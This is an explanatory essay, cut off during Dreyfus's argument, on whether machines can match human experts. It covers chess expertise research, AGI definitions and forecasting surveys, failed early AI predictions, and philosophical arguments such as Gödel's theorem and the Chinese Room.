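# Will machines reason, generalise and learn as well as human experts, and what would happen to human faculties?

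## What would it mean for a machine to match a human expert?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science in which researchers try to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. Since the 1950s, some researchers have claimed that machines will one day do any mental work a human expert can do, and a few have predicted the year. A machine that does an expert's work at least as well as the expert has reached *expert parity*.

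The claim combines four questions: whether a machine can do such work, when one will, whether machines would then replace the people who do it now, and what would happen to people's own abilities if they handed the work over. Evidence on one of these is weak evidence on the others. A proof that physics allows a machine doctor would not establish when one would arrive. A machine that diagnosed better than every physician in the country might still replace none of them, if the law required a physician's signature, or if hospitals hired more physicians because each could now treat more patients. And physicians who left diagnosis to a machine could lose their skill through lack of practice, even if the machine was worse at it than they had been.

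### An unfamiliar patient

Suppose a physician sees a man with a fever, a rash and swollen joints. His symptoms match no patient or textbook page she remembers. She asks where he has been and learns that he returned from the tropics a week ago. She lists the infections that would fit and orders a test to distinguish between the two most likely. The result shows which one he has, and he recovers. Four months later a woman comes in with the same symptoms, and the physician suspects the right illness within a minute.

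*Reasoning* is drawing conclusions through steps that depend on one another, so that an error in one can spoil the result. If the physician had misheard the travel dates, she would have drawn up the wrong list, chosen the wrong test and learned nothing useful from it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), similarly defines reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles, and adds that automatic pattern matching would typically not count. The kinds of reasoning it lists include abduction, the search for the most likely explanation of a set of observations, which is what most diagnosis involves.

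*Generalisation* is performing well on problems unlike those seen in training. The physician generalised with the man, whose illness was new to her, but hardly at all with the woman. An examiner who saw only the second consultation could not tell whether the physician was generalising. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues want tests built from private questions that the system cannot have seen before.

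*Learning from experience* means getting better at a kind of work, and staying better, by doing it and seeing the results. If the physician had forgotten the man by evening, she would still have reasoned and generalised well, but she would have learned nothing.

### How people become experts

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* distinguishes intelligence, which is pure reasoning ability, from expert knowledge, which comes from experience and training. Chess was unusually useful to psychologists studying the effects of that experience, because players' records show who is better. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many possible moves as weaker players do, perhaps fewer, but consider better ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

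In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games, at about the 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. After five seconds they hid each position and asked the player to reproduce it on an empty board. On the first attempt the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random instead, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

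So the master's memory was no better in general. Chase and Simon proposed that everyone's short-term memory holds only around five items, but that a master's items are larger because he sees a familiar group of four or five pieces as one unit, a *chunk*. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed the players as they placed the pieces. When players copied a position that stayed in plain view, the pieces they placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, and the gaps were longer when they had to look back. Players rebuilding a position from memory showed a similar pattern of bursts and pauses.

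The sample was only three players, though the results agreed with de Groot's. Later work has qualified the finding. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 meta-analysis in which Fernand Gobet and Simon himself found that experts have a slight but robust advantage even on random boards, apparently because a few familiar groups of pieces still occur by chance. *Expert Memory*, a comparison of four theories, found chunking consistent with most of the data but rated its successor, template theory, highest. In template theory, chunks that experts meet often grow into larger frames with slots for the details that vary.

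This blurs the line between reasoning and pattern matching. Much of what a chess master does is also pattern matching, so the objection that a machine "only matches patterns" doesn't by itself set it apart from an expert. The objection is stronger in the case of the unfamiliar patient, for whom the physician had no stored pattern to retrieve.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concluded that intuition built on experience deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice in it, with quick and unequivocal feedback. They mostly agreed, though they had expected not to, since Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had spent his admiring the intuition of fire commanders. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous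 infections before blood tests came back positive, because the infants showed signs of infection and the nurses had seen many sick infants. Stock pickers lack reliable cues, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already be reflected in the price. In either case, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

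The standard set by "the human expert" therefore varies widely. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" because the same physician is expert in some diagnoses and not in others. Experts are easy to beat where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgment with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in 65. Kahneman and Klein warn against reading this as proof of human incompetence, because the tasks were mostly noisy ones on which the formulas were often wrong too. Beating professionals on such a task therefore shows less about a machine's ability than matching the nurses would.

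### Written rules and trained networks

Engineers have used two main approaches to put this kind of skill into a machine. In the *symbolic* approach, people write the knowledge as explicit rules, which a program applies. One rule might be to consider dengue if a patient has a fever and a rash and has been in the tropics in the past two weeks. Anyone can trace how the program reached its conclusion and fix the rule that caused an error. The hard part is getting the rules. Kahneman and Klein's nurses could not at first explain how they recognised an infection. Researchers had to use structured interviews about particular incidents to identify the cues the nurses used, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature.

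A *neural network* needs no such rules. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns numbers standing for an input, such as the words of a medical chart, into numbers standing for an answer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives, adds them up and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers are the network's *weights*, and large networks have many billions of them. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. During training, a program compares each answer with the right one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have brought the answer closer, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. After enough adjustments, the network has learned patterns that nobody wrote down and that nobody can easily read off the weights.

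A *language model* is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, considers this task special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, a model must have learned some medicine to continue a sentence that begins "The fever, the rash and the recent trip suggest".

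Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. For much of this they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model learns by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Kahneman and Klein wrote their conditions for people, but something like them applies here too. A checker can grade a calculation at once and without ambiguity, but a diagnosis of a patient who never comes back would give a network no feedback, just as it gives the physician none.

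When training ends, developers normally leave the weights fixed. The model then works with those weights and its *context*, which is the text available to it, including the question, any attached documents and its own working so far. A model can learn a lot from context, and may well do better with the second patient if given the notes on the first. But it loses what it learned from context unless something saves it. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and that a properly adaptive system would also keep new knowledge and skills over time.

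Engineers call the software around a model its *harness*. It controls what information the model receives, what is kept and which tools the model can use, such as a search engine or another program. The same model can therefore score differently in different harnesses. Burnell and colleagues say that crediting the model with the difference is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They would still test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use, and they would give the human participants the same tools.

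### What counts as general intelligence

A network that reads chest scans as well as a radiologist has matched an expert, but it may be unable to do anything else. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Musser points out that breadth and level of ability are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. There is no agreement on how much of either AGI requires. By some older definitions it arrived years ago, but OpenAI didn't suggest it might be here until September 2026.

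*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten abilities, taken from research on human intelligence tests, and gives each ten points, for a total of 100. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was new at the time, scored 57, with full marks for mathematics, seven out of ten for reasoning about novel problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

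*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that 57 is not the right summary of that profile, because human abilities depend on one another and a score should not let strengths make up for a missing ability. Multiplying GPT-5's ten marks instead of adding them gives zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the point. They say that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

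Burnell and colleagues prefer to compare the machine with actual people. They would give the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the share of the sample that the machine outperforms on each of ten faculties. Neither measure involves an expert, so a machine could outperform most adults on every faculty and still know less cardiology than a cardiologist.

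*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is a much more demanding standard. The term comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, this one takes account of price and covers every specialism. A machine that equalled a well-educated adult on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, but cost more to run than a worker's wages, would be AGI by their definition but not HLMI. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a third sort of definition, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A system with no lasting memory could conceivably meet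 that definition and fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, who remark that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Small changes in a question's wording can change the forecast. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These forecasts are now old, but the gap of about 70 years is still striking, because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suspect the framing. They note that the people asked about occupations first had to think about particular ones, such as surgeon and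 truck driver.

### A test, a task and a job

A medical exam gives candidates a tidy summary of a patient's case and a question with a known answer. Parity on a *test* means scoring as well as the expert on such questions. It is little evidence of parity in work where nobody has organised the information beforehand, and Burnell and colleagues insist that their own tests are no substitute for trying a system out in the setting where people will use it.

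Parity on a *task* means producing a piece of real work, such as a referral letter, as well as the expert would. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 judgments of AI output from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Success meant work of minimally sufficient quality, which is a lower standard than an expert's best work.

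A *job* combines many tasks, and an error in one can affect those that follow. Suppose a machine has to complete five tasks, each dependent on the one before, and succeeds at each 70% of the time. If the failures are independent and no one catches mistakes, it completes all five about one time in six (0.7 to the fifth power is 0.17). People make mistakes too, and a machine that checks its own work will do better. But a job also includes work that isn't on any task list, such as deciding what to do next and noticing when the referral letter describes the wrong problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI researchers, who must manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether an idea improved a model. Kahneman and Klein thought such slow feedback was bad for human expertise.

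AI research is also where companies have gone furthest in handing tasks to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a six-level scale, from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. It judges that the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of research entirely, including most of the coding. Anthropic, one of those companies, estimates that over 90% of its work is at level 3 or above. Level 3 is called "AI collaborates", so a person still does part of the work.

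## What did the early proponents predict, and what happened?

Almost from the start, researchers predicted when machines would match human experts, and nearly all of the dates they gave have passed. Several made their predictions just after writing programs that did things no machine had done before. The most impressive of these programs proved theorems in logic.

### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1956 and tried it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had set out to derive mathematics from pure logic. Finding a proof is harder than the mechanical task of checking one, because many steps are legal at every point and few lead to a proof.

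One early theorem in the book states that if a proposition implies its own negation, it is false. In symbols, this is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The program worked backwards from the theorem, looking for an axiom of a similar shape. One axiom is (p ∨ p) → p, or "if p or p is true, then p is true". Replacing p with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p → ¬p, which proves the theorem. When no axiom fitted this way, the program looked for a known result of the form "A implies B", where B was the theorem it had to prove, and then tried to prove A.

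Simon and Newell called such rules of thumb *heuristics*. Heuristics save a lot of searching but can fail. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. It found a new proof of theorem 2.85, and Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* describes this proof as more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's. The program's inventors had not expected that, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. They submitted a paper with the program as a co-author to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it.

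This was reasoning in the sense used here, since each step depended on the one before. But the domain was very small, with a handful of axioms and an exact criterion for success.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk was joint work with Newell, and the society's journal published it the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It was about problems that managers solve by judgment because nobody can state them in numbers. Simon said that computers would soon start solving such problems too, and that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create".

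He did warn them that successful examples were still very few. His list, reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, included a program that could tell the letter O from A, one that designed small electric motors and one that played a fair game of checkers, as well as the Logic Theorist. He and Newell based four predictions for the next ten years on these examples and the speed of progress.

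Early proponents predicted that a computer would be world chess champion. This took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997.

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem by 1967, but none did. The first success arguably came in 1996, when a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Even then, the program proved the theorem but did not discover it, because a person had thought of the conjecture.

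*A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.* This prediction is hard to assess because it doesn't specify which critics, or how many. Simon had already heard from "a competent judge" that music composed by a computer at the University of Illinois was aesthetically interesting. But in 1967 no computer had a reputation among critics as a composer.

*Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.* Psychologists were slow to do this. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, and found that as late as 1969 it had run no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 its computer was used for about 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. The idea that thinking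 is a kind of computation spread widely only after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. The prediction was right about the direction of the field, but treating the mind as a computer is much looser than writing theories as programs.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once that it was irresponsible to use words like "think" and "create" about machines without defining them. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people. In his *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman also proposed a "Principle of Optimism" for forecasters, which was never to make negative predictions.

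Simon never recanted his predictions. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport emailed him to ask for a citation for the one about chess (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon replied that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again. That assessment is defensible only if one ignores the deadline he set, "within ten years".

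### The other early dates

Alan Turing had made a more careful forecast seven years before the Pittsburgh talk. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. He thought the machine would need a memory of about a billion binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had more than that on its disk, but no program could play the game that well until about 25 years later. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute games when it was told to adopt a persona. Passing for a person for five minutes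 is much less than doing an expert's work.

The British mathematician I. J. Good was bolder, guessing in 1959 that a really useful "artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if anyone managed to build one within a hundred years. Once it was good enough, he thought, people could have it design a better machine, and an "explosion" of progress would follow. In 1962 he estimated that the explosion would come in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His 1965 article defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

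Muehlhauser (2016), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, traced many of these forecasts to their original texts to check what the forecasters had actually claimed. The table lists the main forecasts.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; met by 2025 |
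| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; partly met in 1996 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed on any ordinary reading |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Most psychological theories take the form of programs or statements about them | 1967 | Missed; a looser version spread from the late 1970s |
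| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | No fixed date; Minsky died in 2016 | Not met in his lifetime |
| 1962 | Good | Machines begin an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 | Missed |
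| 1967 | Minsky | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |

In 1959, Good gave 1979 as his central date for reaching the goal. Eleven years later, in 1970, he postponed it by fifteen years, to 1994. He did publish the change, and he gave margins of error that readers could check.

### What the famous quotations leave out

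The table omits the most notorious forecast of the period because Minsky, a founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, probably never made it. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up".

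Errors in the article support him. As Muehlhauser points out, Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's actual views in 1970 are harder to establish. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything similar before 1977. Nobody disputes that Minsky was optimistic in what he wrote in 1967.

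Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this without the rest of the passage. They also misdate it. Swarthmore College's account, for example, has him say it in the late 1960s, with 1985 as the deadline. Simon went on to say that people would keep many jobs, including work on rough ground and face-to-face services, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant anything like human-level machines. That seems too generous, because Simon wrote that machines would be *technologically* capable of all human work, and then made a separate economic argument about who would do it. He didn't predict mass unemployment by 1980, but he was wrong about what machines would be able to do.

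Others at the time were much more cautious. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people and computers would think in partnership for a period, which he guessed might last 10 years or 500. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to talk John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, out of his doubts. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait.

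The first survey of the field, in 1972, suggests that the optimists were a minority. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Of those who estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years, or after 2022 (the percentages are rounded). So roughly three-quarters thought the goal was more than 20 years away. Nobody asked them how confident they were.

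### Why the dates failed

Many early researchers supposed that if a program could play great chess, its designers would have found the core of human thought and could apply it elsewhere. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who described this belief in 1983, remarked that nobody seemed to have considered all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional. Simon's own experiment with William Chase also suggested that chess skill is specialised, because the master's advantage vanished when the pieces were placed at random. The machine that eventually beat the world champion could do almost nothing except play chess.

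Researchers also expected methods that worked on simplified problems to work on bigger versions of them, but the methods often failed. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that the MIT laboratory seemed to be in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. A few years later, he said, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that" and the problems looked harder.

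The main reason they failed is that the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn. A program that looks one move ahead for each side has to check 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play, and each further move for both sides multiplies that number by 900. At a million lines a second, the program needs less than a second to look two moves ahead, 12 minutes for three, about a week for four and nearly 19 years for five.

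Faster hardware helps surprisingly little because each extra move by both sides multiplies the work by 900. A computer a thousand times faster can search only about one move further in the same time.

The optimists knew this. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field finished in 1960, put the number of move choices in a complete search of checkers at about 10 to the power 40, and in chess at about 10 to the power 120. He calculated that even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long over chess, and concluded that a program must use heuristics, based on what is known in advance, to decide which possibilities to try. But he and his colleagues overestimated how far heuristics would carry over from one kind of problem to another. A rule that narrows a search in chess is no use in translating Russian, so people had to supply new knowledge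 for each new subject.

### Lighthill's report

This became the central argument of the most damaging review the field ever received. Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI research funding, and it asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his review in 1973. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called it a "highly personal view".

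Lighthill divided the field into three groups of researchers. One was automating particular tasks, and another was using computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought both had done respectable work, though less than they had hoped. The third group built "robots", his word for any machine or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. This group was supposed to connect the other two by discovering general principles of intelligence, and he thought it was failing.

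Lighthill's evidence was that programs succeeded only when people had built detailed knowledge of one subject into them. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements, did well because its developers had studied that problem in great detail. The best chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, but he credited even this mainly to the people who had written the formula for judging positions, with the computer adding speed. Programs meant to solve problems in general had always disappointed, because without such knowledge the "combinatorial explosion", as he called the growth of possibilities, overwhelmed them. A program that could solve problems over a wide field seemed to him "as remote as ever".

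Lighthill considered the strongest counterexample, a program Terry Winograd had just written that could hold a conversation in English about coloured blocks on a table. He admired it, but noted that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a few blocks, and argued that the combinatorial explosion would severely hinder any attempt to extend the method to wider subjects.

Some of Lighthill's correspondents predicted all-purpose, human-level intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. Lighthill thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and organise a large body of knowledge before the end of the century. His forecast was much more accurate than theirs. The British government later ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

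Lighthill was less reliable on what machines could never do in practice. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on handwritten cheques. He also thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent Winograd's work from being extended to broader subjects, but language models now converse about almost anything. His argument was sound for the methods of 1972, and he was right that a program needs a lot of knowledge. But he assumed that people would have to supply that knowledge, whereas language models acquire it in training.

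### What failed dates are evidence of

When a forecast's date passes without the predicted event, the timing was wrong, but the event may still be possible. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Anyone who concluded in 1968, when the ten years were up, that this would never happen would have been wrong. The later success in chess doesn't show that the remaining goals will also be met. It is a separate question whether there are independent reasons to think those goals impossible, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued about the methods of the 1960s.

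In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts disagreed widely, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish their predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. If people in different decades keep predicting the same interval, it probably reflects how people make forecasts more than how advanced the machines are.

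Their database has weaknesses. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from the same search and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The database's compilers worked with an institute whose co-founder belonged to the futurist circle, so they found the forecasts that circulated there. A search by people from another community might have produced quite a different list.

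The early record is probably also biased towards optimists. Most papers from the 1950s and 1960s gave no date. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, and a forecast of three to eight years, even one that nobody made, is more quotable than "not for a long time".

It is also an exaggeration to say that the field has promised human-level machines in every decade since. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. One configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The collection contains only three forecasts of anything like human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. AI researchers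 themselves coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another about inflated expectations.

So the record is a poor basis for a general rule, such as adding thirty years to any expert's forecast. It does justify suspicion when a forecaster infers general ability from a striking demonstration but can't explain why the method will keep working as the problems grow. Looking back in 2020, the blog Conversable Economist similarly suggested that the people who know a field best may be too excited by its advances to see the difficulties.

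It is unclear whether a careful person could have seen this at the time. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject in the 1960s, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus. But he says he can't be sure, because he read Dreyfus already knowing how the next fifty years turned out.

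## Is there any proof that machines cannot do it?

The usual argument that a machine could match an expert starts from physics. A brain is a physical system, physical systems follow laws, and a computer can calculate the consequences of any precisely stated laws. So a computer could in principle imitate a brain, including a cardiologist's. Few neuroscientists would object to the first premise. Most seem to assume that physical processes ultimately explain mental ones, according to *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, though the paper suggests that some of the explanations may be too complex for anyone to work out.

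In 1936 Turing described a *universal* machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine if given a description of it. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to nature, proposing that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is a conjecture about physics, so the argument that machines can match human experts isn't a proof either.

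In 1961 Claude Shannon added two caveats to the claim that a computer can imitate anything. The imitation may be slow, and people must be able to describe what they want imitated. Either could defeat the argument in practice. A simulated brain might take too long to diagnose a patient for the diagnosis to be useful, and nobody has a description of a brain that a computer could run.

But a machine doctor could reach the right diagnosis without simulating a brain, just as Deep Blue played chess without simulating one. A proof of impossibility would therefore have to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Several people have claimed to have such a proof, or something close to one.

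### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the most famous attempt in 1961, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed it in two books, in 1989 and 1994. In outline:

1. A computer that does mathematics applies fixed rules to fixed axioms, which makes it a *formal system*.
2. For every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the system cannot prove.
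3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. So a human mathematician can do something that the computer cannot.

The second premise is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F, a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F did prove it, F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

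The weak point is the third premise. Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true *if* F is consistent, and a computer can prove that conditional too. To go further than the computer, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. She may have good grounds to think so if F is simple, but she would have no way to tell if F were complicated enough to reproduce everything she can do.

Lucas replied in 1976 that people must assume their own consistency if thought is to be possible. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig answer in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence from the early 2000s, that people are inconsistent even in careful mathematics. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, helped get him elected to the Royal Society, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake in it. Russell and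 Norvig also offer the sentence "J. R. Lucas cannot consistently assert that this sentence is true." Everyone else can consistently assert it, but nobody thinks less of Lucas because he can't.

The argument still has defenders. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* maintains that people can construct a proof of Kruskal's tree theorem, a result about infinite sequences of branching diagrams, and computers cannot, because people can step outside a logical system and define a new one. Yet the paper accepts that a computer can check a proof in set theory. That seems to refute the claim in principle, because a program that can check any proof can also find one by checking all possible proofs in order of length. The search would be absurdly slow, but that objection falls under Shannon's first proviso rather than Gödel's theorem.

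Penrose suggested that brains exploit effects of quantum gravity that no ordinary computer could reproduce. If he were right, the argument from physics would fail, because being a physical system would not make the brain computable. But physicists have no accepted theory of quantum gravity, and his main reason for expecting it to be uncomputable is the Gödel argument itself. Even a sound version of that argument would show only that people can recognise certain peculiar sentences of arithmetic as true, which physicians and lawyers don't need to do.

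### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a book of rules in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which turn out to be excellent answers. He knows no Chinese and has no idea what he is talking about. His argument was this:

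1. A computer program manipulates symbols by their form alone.
2. A man who follows such a program by hand could answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker.
3. He would still not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the man is only part of the machine, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. Philosophers have argued about this ever since.

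Whether machines can match human experts does not depend on whether Searle's Chinese room argument succeeds, because Searle grants in his second premise that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Russell and Norvig distinguish the *weak AI* hypothesis, that machines could act as if they were intelligent, from the *strong AI* hypothesis, that such machines would really be thinking. Searle was attacking the strong AI hypothesis. His argument cannot support a claim about performance, such as that a system without understanding would eventually give a stupid answer, because in his story the answers are always good.

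Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't leave anyone wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of thought to be thought. Russell and Norvig respond that a simulation of addition *is* addition, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. Much expert work is like chess in this respect. If a program identifies a patient's infection correctly without understanding anything, the physician can still prescribe the right drug.

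### Know-how and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, also a philosopher, did argue about performance. He began in the 1960s, when nearly everyone in the field was writing rules, and he set out his case at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972):

1. A computer can act only by applying explicit rules to explicit facts.
2. Experts act mostly on know-how, which they acquire through their bodies and by growing up among other people, and which includes a sense of what matters in a situation.
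3. No set of rules can capture this sense, because people would need further rules to say when each rule applies.
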